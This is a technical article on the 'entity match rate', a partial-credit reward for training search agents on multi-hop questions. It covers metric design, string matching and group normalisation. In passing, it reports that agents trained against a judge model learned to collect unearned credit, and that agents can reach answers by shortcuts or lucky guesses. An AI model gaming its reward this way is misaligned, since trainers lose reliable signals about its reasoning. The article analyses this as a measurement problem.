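# Entity match rate: scoring an agent's reasoning by the reference entities it names when its answer is wrong

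## Multi-hop questions and the case for partial credit

The entity match rate scores the reasoning of a search agent, a language model that answers questions by searching for information and reading what it finds. Whoever writes a question for such an agent can also list the people, places, works and events that lead to the answer. The rate is the share of these reference entities that the agent names as it works. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, proposed the rate as a sign of how well an agent had reasoned, mainly for cases where its final answer was wrong.

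The measure applies to multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, often by finding one entity in order to look up the next. One example from Zhao and colleagues asks who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*. A solver has to find the actor, Leonardo DiCaprio, then his 1997 film, *Titanic*, and then its director, James Cameron.

Suppose two attempts at this question both fail. In the first, the agent works out that DiCaprio won the award and finds *Titanic*, but gets the last step wrong and answers "Steven Spielberg". In the second, the agent takes the question to be about *The Revenant* itself and answers with its director, "Alejandro González Iñárritu", without naming DiCaprio or *Titanic*. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both attempts zero, although the first agent had only one fact left to find and the second had misread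 the question. Zhao and colleagues use the term "near-miss" for the first kind of failure, in which the final answer is wrong but the reasoning before it was largely right.

Not every multi-hop question is a chain like this one. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA*, a dataset of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. They use the term "bridge entity" for something like DiCaprio, which a solver must identify before taking the next step. Of 100 questions they sorted by hand, 42 required finding a bridge entity first, 27 compared two entities (for instance, by asking whether two rock bands had the same number of members), and 15 asked for the one entity that fitted several descriptions. Comparison questions usually contain both names, so repeating them does not show that an agent has found anything.

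### How a search agent works

Most search agents run a loop that comes from *ReAct* (2022). The model first writes a thought in free text. It then takes an action, usually a tool call, and the tool returns text called the observation. The thought's only effect is to add to the text the model reads before its next step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of calling a tool.

The agents that Zhao and colleagues trained had two tools. The search tool accepted several queries at a time and returned ten results for each, with titles, snippets and URLs. The visit tool opened web pages and passed them to a second language model, which extracted information relevant to the agent's stated goal. On the *Revenant* question, an agent might search for the winner of the award, name DiCaprio in a thought, search for his 1997 films, name *Titanic* in another thought, and open a page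 about the film.

One complete attempt, from first thought to final answer, is a rollout. Zhao and colleagues write a rollout of $T$ steps as

$$\mathcal{H} = (\tau_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, \tau_T, a_T),$$

where $\tau$ stands for a thought, $a$ for an action and $o$ for an observation. The last action is the answer itself, so no observation follows it.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can take different routes through the same question. For each question, the trainer samples a group of rollouts, often eight, and adjusts the model towards the ones that scored better than the rest of their group. If all the answers are wrong, right-or-wrong scoring gives them all zero, so the trainer has no basis for preferring one over another. *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu et al., 2025) drops such questions during training, along with the ones that every rollout gets right.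 A dropped group of eight failures may contain several near-misses, which the model then doesn't learn from.

Right-or-wrong scoring reduces a whole rollout to a one or a zero, so it wastes more information as rollouts get longer. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary multi-hop questions take an agent only one or two turns of the loop, while OpenAI's o3 needed up to 40 tool calls for some of the harder questions built for the paper. Gao and colleagues saw training rollouts with more than 40 tool calls and 150,000 tokens (word fragments) of generated text. The loop has changed little since. The agent in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) has only a search tool, with up to three queries a turn, and keeps searching and reasoning until it answers or runs out of steps.

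### Earlier forms of partial credit

Researchers who build question-answering datasets were giving partial credit well before search agents existed. The simplest form is word-overlap F1, which compares the given answer with the reference answer. Precision $P$ is the share of the given answer's words that occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the given answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

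$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Against the reference "James Cameron", the answer "James Francis Cameron" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. That is reasonable for a correct answer with slightly different wording. But "James Brooks" would get 0.5 for sharing a first name, while "Steven Spielberg" and "Alejandro González Iñárritu" both get zero. F1 depends only on the words in the final answer and ignores the reasoning behind it, so it cannot distinguish the near-miss from the misreading. Gao and colleagues still used F1 as a training reward for their smaller models, multiplied by a score for correct formatting. For their strongest model, they used another language model to judge the answers.

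Yang and colleagues had the crowd workers who wrote the HotpotQA questions also mark the sentences a reader needs to answer them, which the dataset calls supporting facts. One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album *Apple* came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and finding it requires identifying the member as the singer Andrew Wood. The supporting facts are five sentences from two articles. A system selects the sentences it predicts are supporting facts and receives an F1 score for its selection, so it can earn credit for finding the right evidence even when its answer is wrong.

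HotpotQA's joint score multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the selected sentences, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products. A model whose answer shares no word with the reference therefore gets a joint score of zero, even if it selected the right evidence. With ten paragraphs to read per question, the baseline model's F1 on the development set was 58.3 for answers, 66.7 for supporting facts, and 40.9 jointly.

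Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, repeat the objection that a system can identify supporting facts without showing how it reasoned, because it only has to classify each sentence as needed or not. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, records the reasoning steps as evidence triples, each made of a subject, a property and an object from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. For a question about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, the first triple gives the 6th Earl as the father of the 7th, and the second gives the 5th Earl as the father of the 6th. The system has to generate the triples itself, and its score depends on how many it gets right. Unlike a list of names, the triples include the relation between the entities, in this case who fathered whom.

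*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) has the closest equivalent to a reference list. It builds about 25,000 questions out of simpler ones, joining two questions when the answer to the first is a named entity that the second mentions. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" breaks down into where Giles died (Belfast), which part of the United Kingdom Belfast is in (Northern Ireland) and what the currency is there (pound sterling). Every question comes with its sub-questions, their answers and the supporting paragraphs, so Belfast and Northern Ireland can be used directly as reference entities. *ConRAG* (2026) counts 2,417 answerable questions in *MuSiQue*'s validation set, of which 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four.

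Trivedi and colleagues built their dataset this way because models could often answer the older questions by a shortcut. One HotpotQA question asks for the satirical novel that the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was best known for. A model can answer it without identifying the writer as Kurt Vonnegut, because the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. To exclude such shortcuts, Trivedi's team blanked out the first answer in the second question of each pair, and discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer. Partial credit also depends on excluding shortcuts, because an agent that takes one can skip a listed entity and lose credit for it without having made a mistake.

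All these annotations suit a system that reads a few supplied paragraphs, ten per question in 2WikiMultiHopQA and twenty in MuSiQue. An agent on the open web reads pages that nobody has marked up, and may find the same fact in a different sentence on a different site, so sentence labels are of little use. An entity's name, however, is usually much the same from site to site.

### Questions built from entities

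Training a search agent takes many hard questions, and the older datasets contain few. Gao and colleagues began with 304,000 questions, mostly from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They removed those that their trained model never solved, solved at least half the time or solved with hardly any searching, which left about 16,000. They and others therefore generate questions automatically, and Zhao and colleagues take their reference entities from two of these methods.

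ASearcher, a system by Gao and colleagues, makes an easy question harder in rounds. It might start with "When was Michael P. Hein born?" An operation called injection replaces his name with the facts that he was the first County Executive of Ulster County, New York, and an alumnus of Eckerd College. Another injection adds his decision to let the Catskill Mountain Railroad keep running between Kingston and Hurley. A second operation, fuzzing, makes a detail vaguer, so the railroad becomes "a historic mountain railway". After each change, a language model checks that the question is clear and that the recorded facts support the answer. The researchers also check for other answers that would fit, and discard questions that a strong model can answer without tools. From 14,107 starting questions they obtained 25,624 finished ones, with an average of 4.27 injections and 2.10 fuzzings each.

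Li and colleagues built SailorFog-QA from graphs. Their program starts with one entity from Wikidata, gathers text about it from the web, and adds related entities as new linked nodes. It then picks existing nodes at random and extends the graph from them, which produces a densely connected graph rather than a simple chain. To make a question, the program samples part of the graph, writes a question and answer about that part, and obscures the details. For example, an exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", and a founder's name is reduced to an initial. *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, SailorFog-QA-2, with a more densely connected graph and kinds of uncertainty beyond obscured details.

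Both methods build questions by hiding known entities, so those entities can be listed. Zhao and colleagues list every entity that the program selected or altered for ASearcher, and the nodes of the sampled part of the graph for SailorFog-QA. One of their questions describes a European naval officer who led a polar expedition on a ship named after an Austrian admiral, later proposed an international scientific initiative, and received a high honour from a British geographical society. The answer is Karl Weyprecht, and the listed entities are the ship *Tegetthoff*, the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal.

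Trainers normally discard this list, since right-or-wrong scoring needs only the question and the answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that other ways of grading an agent's intermediate steps are impractical on the web. A model that grades each step needs labelled examples, which are expensive to collect for pages that keep changing, and methods that branch into many alternative continuations are too slow when a single rollout has dozens of tool calls. The entity list already exists, and a program can search a text for its names with very little computation.

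The list records how somebody built the question, though, which may not be the only way to solve it. In the *Revenant* example the two are the same, because nobody can work through the question as posed without the actor and the film. But Li and colleagues designed SailorFog-QA to have no predefined path to the answer, and an agent might identify Weyprecht from the ship and the polar initiative without looking up the medal. The names on such a list are better read as clues to the answer than as required steps.

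### Reasoning text and answer text

Zhao and colleagues look for the reference entities only in the agent's thoughts. They exclude observations, so a name that appears only in a search result earns nothing. They also exclude the text of the final answer. In the *Revenant* near-miss, the final answer, "Steven Spielberg", contains neither DiCaprio nor *Titanic*, but the reasoning before it names both. In training, they use the rate as partial credit only for wrong answers, since a correct answer already earns full marks.

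Some variants do examine the answer. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) have their agents finish with an explanation and citations as well as an answer, and a judge model checks whether this final response names each hidden entity. The check is the first stage of a stricter score, which also requires that the cited pages support the facts about those entities and that the facts connect to the answer. Zhang and colleagues add this score only when the answer is correct, because they are concerned with agents that reach a right answer through a shortcut or a lucky invention. Their entity check and the match rate can differ for the same rollout, for example when an agent names *Titanic* in its thoughts but leaves the film out of its final response.

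## Choosing the reference entities and deciding what counts as a match

Computing the rate requires deciding which entities to list, which part of the rollout to search, and when a name counts as found. The score can depend heavily on these decisions. For the question about the polar explorer Karl Weyprecht, Zhao and colleagues print a successful rollout and a failed one. In the failed rollout, the agent answered Julius von Payer, who led the same expedition alongside Weyprecht. The agent named two of the three listed entities, the ship and the medal, in its thoughts but none in its final answer, so the rollout scores 2/3 if one searches the thoughts and zero if one searches only the final answer.

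### Where the list comes from

Reference entities are easiest to get from the program that generated the question. Zhao and colleagues keep the entities that ASearcher selected or altered and the nodes that SailorFog-QA sampled. They expect few errors in these lists because ASearcher injects facts only about the entity it selected, and SailorFog-QA builds each question around its sampled nodes.

The published examples give some reason to check anyway. The first rewrite of ASearcher's question about Michael P. Hein's date of birth mentions Eckerd College, and the next one drops it. A list of entities from every round could still include Eckerd College, although the finished question gives an agent no reason to look it up. One sample question that Li and colleagues print for SailorFog-QA asks for a musical piece associated with a South American capital, but the printed answer is "the Rue de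 Rivoli", a street in Paris. That may only be a mistake in preparing the paper, but a similar mistake in the data would attach the wrong entities to a question.

Zhao and colleagues argue that stray entities do little harm in training, since all the rollouts in a group will probably miss them. This is correct for the normalised rate, which divides each rollout's rate by the highest in its group. Suppose a list has two entities, and one rollout names both while another names one. Their normalised rates are 1 and 1/2. If the list also contains an irrelevant third entity that neither names, the plain rates fall to 2/3 and 1/3, but the normalised rates are still 1 and 1/2. The argument doesn't apply when some rollouts name a stray entity by accident, or to the plain rate, which is too low for both rollouts in this example.

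Many question sets come without a list of reference entities. Zhang and colleagues consider the need for recorded entities a weakness of Zhao's method, so they have a language model extract the hidden entities from the question instead. For the *Revenant* question, such a model would mark the actor, the 1997 film and the director as entities to identify. They instruct the model not to guess who or what these are, so it returns placeholders with descriptions but no names. Somebody must then fill in the names before a string search is possible, or a judge model can read the agent's text and decide whether it identifies each entity.

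Extraction can also produce a very fine-grained list. The worked example in Zhang's prompt, a question about two married activists and the information office of their political movement, yields fourteen placeholders, including a village, a school, a European country, a wartime period and a year. A simple count gives the village and the country the same weight, even though identifying the village probably takes several searches and an agent might name the country in passing. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method relies on the structure of synthetic multi-hop questions. It may not suit open-ended questions, where some requirements are unstated.

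A third source is the known answer. In *ABSeeker*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a model the question, the correct answer and a set of search tools, and ask it to find the evidence that connects them. In one example the answer is the skincare brand CeraVe. The model recovers six clues, including the ingredient (ceramides), the company that bought the brand (L'Oréal), and L'Oréal's founder (Eugène Schueller), who graduated in 1904. This method gives real names backed by web pages, and it needs no record of how the question was written. It requires a search run for each question, but only once. Some of the clues are facts, such as the graduation year, so anyone making an entity list would have to pick out the names.

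Working backwards means prompting the model to prove that the given answer is correct, so it may assemble a plausible chain of evidence even when the answer is wrong. For questions that a program built from entities, the recorded list is the better starting point, once someone has removed the entities that don't belong. Working backwards makes more sense for questions that people wrote.

### The answer itself and names already in the question

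The list for the Weyprecht question leaves out Weyprecht, the final answer, but Zhang and colleagues count the final answer as one of the hidden entities. Leaving it out is safer when testing whether the match rate tracks correct answers. An agent that answers correctly has almost always written the answer in its last thought, so including the answer raises the match rate of correct rollouts and creates part of the correlation being tested. If the list held the answer and three other entities, a correct rollout that named none of the other three would still score 1/4.

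A failed rollout can also name the correct answer. In its fifth thought, the agent that chose Payer was trying to establish whether he or Karl Weyprecht, the right man, had received the society's highest honour. It is useful to record whether the answer appeared, but as a separate yes or no rather than as part of the count of intermediate entities. Anyone who reuses SailorFog-QA's graphs should check that the answer isn't in the list of reference entities, because it will often be a node of the sampled subgraph.

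Some answers would be poor list items anyway. The answer to the Hein question, for example, is a date, which an agent can write in several formats.

The reference list should exclude names that are already in the question. Agents often begin by restating the question, as both do in the Weyprecht example, so those names are likely to appear in the first thought, before the agent has searched for anything. ASearcher leaves many names in its questions. The finished Hein question in Gao et al. still mentions Ulster County, Kingston and Hurley. Another of their examples asks for the location of an American Legion post that the question already places in Russellville, Arkansas.

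If a list has two hidden entities and one that is visible in the question, an agent that finds neither hidden entity still scores 1/3. An agent that finds both scores 1, so the two are ranked correctly, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 1 to 2/3. Removing every name on the list that appears in the question fixes this.

### Valid routes that the list leaves out

A harder problem arises when an agent reaches the answer, or gets close to it, through entities that nobody listed. Li and colleagues show a rollout on a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The question asks which computer a software developer first bought with his father, and says that the developer built a solar-powered fridge, lived "in a hole in the map", remembered a conference in Edinburgh and enjoyed caving. The agent found an interview on the news site LWN.net that identified him as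 Joey Hess. It then confirmed the fridge, searched twice for the caving clue before moving on, and correctly answered that the computer was an Atari 130XE.

Another agent could begin with an article about the fridge and never see LWN.net. If the list included LWN.net, this agent would lose credit for a good search. The same would happen to the original agent if the list included some caving club. Joey Hess is the only name that a solver can hardly do without. *ABSeeker* assumes the opposite. Lu and colleagues write that a question's constraints and its verified answer together define a single valid path of evidence, and they give BrowseComp as an example of a benchmark with suitable answers. But a solver can reach the single answer to the Hess question in several ways.

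The problem is worse when a question has more than one correct answer. Li and colleagues inspected SailorFog-QA by hand and found that models scored poorly on it partly for this reason. Blurred clues can fit several answers, and the researchers only guarantee that the recorded one meets the conditions. An agent that finds a different answer that also fits will get no credit for the answer and probably little for its entities, since it took another route, even if its reasoning was sound.

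ASearcher's check for alternative answers removes only some of these questions. Gao and colleagues take the alternatives from a strong model's attempts to answer without tools, so the check misses any that the model didn't produce.

Zhang and colleagues allow for other routes by not requiring the agent's entities to match those used to build the question. The agent passes the identification check if it names something for each placeholder, and later checks test whether the cited pages support what it said. On its own, the identification check would be much too lenient, because an agent that took the Oscar winner in the *Revenant* question to be Tom Hardy would still be counted as having identified "the actor".

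A fixed list is safest when it is short and limited to entities that agents can't easily bypass. If most agents that answer a question correctly never mention a listed entity, that entity is probably optional, and its absence from a failed rollout means little.

### Which text to search

Tool output is the most important text to exclude. Zhao and colleagues calculated normalised rates for the same kind of rollouts in two ways, searching either only the thoughts or the entire rollout. Most failed rollouts had a low rate when they searched only the thoughts, but many more had a high rate when they searched the entire rollout. The researchers then read individual cases to find out why. Often a key name was in a search result, but the agent never picked it out or used it in its reasoning.

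The Weyprecht rollouts show how easily this happens. Both agents' first search returned a snippet that named the ship, the *Tegetthoff*. In its next thought, the failed agent still referred only to a vessel named after an Austrian admiral, and it didn't write the name until the thought after that. A search of the whole rollout would have credited it as soon as the snippet arrived. In other rollouts, the agent never writes the name that its search returned. Each query returns ten results, so a long rollout will contain many names that the agent never used.

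Searching only the thoughts misses entities that an agent names in its tool calls, which it also writes itself. Zhao and colleagues say the agent failed the Weyprecht question because it didn't identify the International Polar Year, which is absent from its thoughts. But when the agent opened the page about the expedition, it told the visit tool to find out whether the leader had later proposed "a Polar Year or similar initiative", so it evidently had the right initiative in mind. One could search both thoughts and tool calls and leave out only the tools' output, though the published comparison doesn't test this option. Searching both would credit more of what an agent knows, and probably also more of its guesses, since agents often put guesses into their queries.

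The boundary between thoughts and observations also differs between agents. In Zhao's set-up, a separate model extracts the relevant information from each web page, and its extract clearly belongs to the observation. The ASearcher agent summarises pages itself, so if a scorer counts these summaries as the agent's reasoning, names copied from web pages will earn credit again. When Gao and colleagues use a large reasoning model as the agent, they also replace its full thinking in the history with a summary, so a scorer could use either version.

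The length of thoughts varies too. Li and colleagues found the reasoning of strong open models too wordy to train on, so they replaced it with a short justification for each action, written by another model. An agent trained to write short thoughts has fewer occasions to name an entity, so two agents with different writing habits may differ in match rate even if they reason and search equally well.

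The remaining option is to search only the final response. Zhang and colleagues do this because the response is what the user receives, so it should contain the entities and their citations. Final responses also tend to give names in full. In one of their rollouts, about a road near Kingston, Ontario, the agent wrote "Royal Military College" and "RMC" in its last thought but "Royal Military College of Canada" in its response.

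This approach only works if the agent has to explain its answer. The agents in Zhao's experiments didn't have to, and the two Weyprecht rollouts differ much more in their answers than in their thoughts. The successful agent happened to add an explanation that named all three entities. The failed one praised Payer in general terms and named none, even though it had found the right expedition and the right ship. Thoughts are better for recognising near-misses, while the final response is better for checking whether a user could follow how the agent got to its answer.

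### Exact strings, variants and judge models

Zhao and colleagues count an entity as mentioned if its full name appears verbatim in at least one thought. Their reasons are that the listed entities are mostly short and definite, the search takes hardly any computation, and an exact string is harder to fake than something that merely sounds right.

Doing without a judge model saves considerable computation. The training run used about 1,000 questions for about five passes, with eight rollouts per question in each pass, for a total of roughly 40,000 rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens each. A judge model would have to read the thoughts in every rollout before training could continue.

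A judge can recognise an entity under any name. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, their judge matched the human decision on 125 of 128 hidden entities (97.7%). Their prompt tells the judge to discuss each entity before deciding, and to accept only identities that the response gives explicitly. However, the test covered just ten rollouts, all from one model before reinforcement learning, and the judge read only final responses, which are far shorter than a full set of thoughts. The result therefore shows that a judge can do the task when the agent hasn't been trained on the judge's scores. In Zhao's preliminary experiments with a judge, the agents learned to get credit they didn't deserve.

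Matching against generated variants is a compromise. Before training, Zhao and colleagues had a language model write five to ten alternatives for each entity, covering paraphrases, abbreviations, regional spellings, common typing errors, and more or less formal names. A program then searched the agent's thoughts for the original name and its alternatives, and counted the entity as matched if any appeared. This takes one model call per entity, regardless of the number of rollouts.

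Counting variants as matches separated correct rollouts from failed ones better than exact matching did. More of the correct rollouts reached a match rate of 1. Fewer of the failed ones stayed at zero, and their rates were more spread out, which suggests that exact matching had missed some near-misses.

The improvement hardly carried over to training. Zhao and colleagues retrained their 30-billion-parameter model with the variants, keeping all other settings the same. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly in a single attempt.

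| Benchmark | Trained with exact matching | Trained with variants |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (its Chinese counterpart) | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch (in-depth research) | 46.7 | 47.0 |

The differences are too small to support a strong conclusion, though the researchers call the results promising. The 0.7-point gain on GAIA amounts to less than one of the 103 questions they used.

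One likely explanation is that training only compares rollouts of the same question. If the agent always writes "RGS" for the Royal Geographical Society, exact matching misses the name in all eight rollouts, and their ranking stays the same. So exact matching may be good enough for training even if it is a poor measure of what an agent has found. Matching name variants is more useful for interpreting the rate itself or comparing two agents, since one may use abbreviations and the other full names.

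### Errors in string matching

These invented examples show the usual ways in which an exact search goes wrong.

| Listed entity | What the agent writes | Exact match | Has the agent found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo DiCaprio | "DiCaprio won for this role" | No | Yes |
| Alejandro González Iñárritu | "directed by Alejandro Gonzalez Inarritu" | No | Yes |
| International Polar Year | "he proposed the IPY" | No | Yes |
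| Apple (the album) | "the Apple Music page won't load" | Yes | No |
| Titanic | "so it can't be Titanic" | Yes | No |
| Titanic | "either Titanic or Good Will Hunting" | Yes | Not yet |

Missed names are common in real rollouts too. The successful agent in the Weyprecht example wrote in its third thought that he might have received "the Founder's Medal or a similar distinction from the Royal Geographical Society". The listed entity is "Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal", so this doesn't count, although the agent plainly meant the same medal. The agent got credit one thought later, when it happened to use the possessive. The failed agent wrote "Carl Weyprecht" in its last thought, which a search for "Karl Weyprecht" would miss. In a response printed by Zhang and colleagues, the agent introduces a Soviet spy as "Nadezhda (Nadya) Ulanovskaya", and the nickname in the middle prevents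 a match. That response also gives the plain name elsewhere. Because one exact mention is enough, a name is less likely to be missed in a long text.

Some of these errors are easy to prevent. A program can ignore capitalization, accents and the difference between straight and curly apostrophes when it compares names. Listing the shortest unambiguous form of each name also helps. "Founder's Medal" would have matched in the third thought, and it could hardly refer to anything else in this question.

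Shorter forms, however, produce more false matches. The surname "Hein" will match "Heineken" unless the program accepts only whole words. "Kingston" could be the town in New York from the Hein question or the city in Ontario from Zhang's. "Tegetthoff" is ambiguous because the ship was named after an admiral. In the successful rollout, the first mention that Zhao and colleagues highlight refers to the admiral, not the ship. This makes little difference there, because anyone who knows the admiral's name also knows the ship's. Loose variants can also cause false matches. "International polar initiative", a paraphrase of "International Polar Year", is close to the question's own wording, so an agent could match it by repeating the question. The search for names already in the question should therefore include the variants.

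Even with better spelling rules, a name still counts as a match when the agent denies or rejects it. The failed agent received credit for the Founder's Medal because its fourth thought mentions the medal as one of two honours that Payer might have won. The agent then concluded that Payer had won the other, the Patron's Medal, and was therefore the explorer it was looking for. The name on the list is correct, but the agent never connected it to Weyprecht. Guesses can also earn credit. In one of the rollouts about the road near Kingston, the agent wonders whether the city famed for its stone buildings is Ottawa or St. Paul. If the city had been Ottawa, the guess would have counted as finding it.

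Lu and colleagues object more generally that entity-based signals cannot establish whether a search or conclusion was valid. Their scorer is a model that reads one step at a time, together with the list of clues. It distinguishes finding a correct clue from wrongly dismissing one and from correctly ruling out a wrong candidate. In the CeraVe example, the agent connects ceramides with the brand at step 22 and gets a high score. At step 56 it abandons CeraVe and returns to a wrong candidate, which gets a low score, and it finally submits a wrong answer. With string matching, ceramides would count as found from step 22 onwards, whatever the agent later decided.

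## Computing and normalising the rate

With a list and a matching rule settled, computing the rate takes only counting. If a question's list has $m$ entities and rollout $i$ names $k_i$ of them, its entity match rate is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{k_i}{m}.$$

An entity counts once, however often the agent names it, and the order of the names makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues call this the raw rate, to distinguish it from the normalised rate, which divides it by the highest raw rate in the group:

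$$\hat{\gamma}_i = \begin{cases} \gamma_i / \gamma_{\max} & \text{if } \gamma_{\max} > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second line covers groups in which no rollout names anything on the list.

The maximum can come from any rollout of the same question, whether its answer was right or wrong. A failed rollout that names four of ten entities scores 0.5 if a correct rollout in the group named eight. If the trainer had not sampled that correct rollout, the same text might have scored 1. Under the formula as written, even a rollout that runs out of tokens can set the maximum and lower the other rollouts' scores, although Zhao and colleagues give it no reward.

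They normalise because questions differ in difficulty. A common scale from 0 to 1 lets them pool rollouts from many questions in one chart, and they consider it essential for stable training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also normalise in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*. They build each question from a path through Wikidata, search the agent's thoughts for the exact titles of the entities on the path, and divide the resulting rate by the highest in the group. Zhang and colleagues normalise their stricter score, the share of checkable statements that a response satisfies, in the same way.

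### What normalising removes

Written out in counts, the list length cancels:

$$\hat{\gamma}_i = \frac{k_i / m}{k_{\max} / m} = \frac{k_i}{k_{\max}}.$$

The normalised rate therefore compares a rollout with the others in its group but does not show how much of the list any of them covered. The two invented questions below each have ten listed entities and four rollouts.

| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
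|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A: entities named | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw rate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised rate | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Question B: entities named | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw rate | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised rate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On question B, a rollout that names one of the ten reference entities gets a normalised rate of 1. That is the same score as the rollout that named eight on question A, and twice the score of the one that named four. Whenever any rollout in a group names a reference entity, at least one rollout in that group gets a 1, so part of any peak at 1 in a chart of normalised rates comes from the normalisation itself.

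Lists of about ten entities are realistic. The judge test by Zhang and colleagues averaged about 13 hidden entities per rollout, while the lists in Wu and colleagues have three to seven. With three entities, the raw rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a single missed spelling changes it by a third.

Normalising discards the absolute rate, which can be informative. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, sampled eight rollouts for each of 320 training questions and measured the share of recorded factual claims for which each rollout had found evidence, without dividing by a group maximum. The median was 42% among rollouts with a correct answer and 26% among the others. Agents that answered correctly had therefore usually found evidence for less than half of the recorded claims, which suggests that many of the claims were not needed. Normalised scores would not have shown this, because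 the best rollout on each question would have scored 1 whether it covered 40% of the claims or all of them.

The division affects training updates only in groups that also contain a correct answer. In a group with only wrong answers, every reward has the same divisor, which cancels when the trainer standardises the rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proves this for a similar kind of score.

### Stray entries on the list

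Zhao's team infers from the way the questions are built that every rollout will probably miss a stray entity, but reports no count.

An example from Wu and colleagues supports normalising the rate. The question asks which organisation keeps the papers of a physician-naturalist who joined an early American expedition to the Red and Ouachita Rivers. The path behind it runs from Annis Field Dunbar through William Dunbar, the Dunbar and Hunter Expedition and George Hunter to the answer, the American Philosophical Society. Their method drops the answer from the list but keeps the starting point, so Annis Field Dunbar is one of the four listed entities, although nothing in the finished question points to her. The agent gave the wrong archive but named the other three entities, so its raw rate is 0.75. If no other rollout names Annis Field Dunbar either, three is the highest count among the rollouts,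 and the normalised rate is 1. The normalised rate is arguably fairer, because the agent found every intermediate entity the question required.

When rollouts do name a stray entry, the harm depends on which rollouts name it. For example, an irrelevant eleventh entity might get onto the list for question A.

| Who names the stray entity | Entities counted | Normalised rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8, 4, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |
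| All four rollouts | 9, 5, 1, 1 | 1, 0.56, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Only the first | 9, 4, 0, 0 | 1, 0.44, 0, 0 |
| Only the last | 8, 4, 0, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.13 |

If all four rollouts name the entity, their order stays the same but the gaps between them shrink, and the two that found nothing get some credit. If only the first names it, the second loses credit although its text hasn't changed. If only the last names it, that rollout moves ahead of one that did equally badly.

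These errors are small because the best rollout found eight real entities. The same mistake is serious on question B, where the best rollout found only one. If the second rollout happens to name the stray entity, it ties with the first at 1. In a group that found no real entities, a single rollout that names the stray one gets 1 and the others get 0. Such groups are most common on hard questions, where right-or-wrong scoring also gives the trainer the least signal.

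Rollouts are most likely to name entities that the question mentions, which is another reason to remove those entities from the list. They are also more likely to name countries, large cities and well-known institutions by chance than an obscure ship. A simple check is to calculate the share of rollouts that name each listed entity. If almost all rollouts name an entity, including those that made no progress, it adds the same amount to almost every count and can be removed.

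### Group size and the strength of the agent

The maximum of a group tends to rise as the group grows, because each extra rollout is another chance of an unusually good one. Suppose an agent names four of ten entities in 90% of its rollouts and eight in the remaining 10%. A typical rollout, with four, scores 0.5 if another in its group reaches eight, and 1 if none does. In a group of $G$ rollouts, its average score is

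$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{\,G-1}.$$

| Rollouts in the group | Average normalised rate of a rollout that names four |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.60 |
| 48 | 0.50 |

The agent behaves identically in every row. Wu and colleagues sample groups of five and Zhao and colleagues sample groups of eight, so their normalised rates would differ even for the same agent on the same questions.

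How much this matters depends on how much an agent's rollouts vary. Search agents' rollouts vary quite a lot, at least in their answers. The agent that Zhao's team trained with exact matching averaged 48.5% on GAIA, but it answered 65.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of three attempts. On BrowseComp, the corresponding figures were 12.9% and 21.0%.

A researcher with many rollouts can measure the effect directly. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which studies how to turn lists of criteria into training rewards, stores 48 rollouts per prompt and repeatedly draws smaller groups from them without replacement. The same procedure would show how fast an agent's average normalised rate falls as groups grow. If the rate still falls noticeably between eight rollouts and sixteen, a figure based on eight reflects the sample size as much as the agent.

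The problem is worse when comparing two agents, because each agent's rates are divided by its own maximum. Suppose both attempt the same question four times. The stronger agent names 8, 4, 4 and 4 of the ten entities, and the weaker names one each time. Their average raw rates are 0.5 and 0.1, but their average normalised rates are 0.625 and 1, so the weaker agent scores higher. Within a group, the average normalised rate is the average count divided by the highest count. It therefore measures how evenly an agent performs, and an agent that names the same small number of entities every time scores very well.

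The same goes for one agent at two points in its training. If its best rollouts improve faster than its typical ones, its average normalised rate falls even though the agent is improving.

Putting both agents' rollouts into one group would restore the order in this example, with averages of 0.625 and 0.125. But adding a third, stronger agent would then change the scores of the first two.

### Rates for comparing agents

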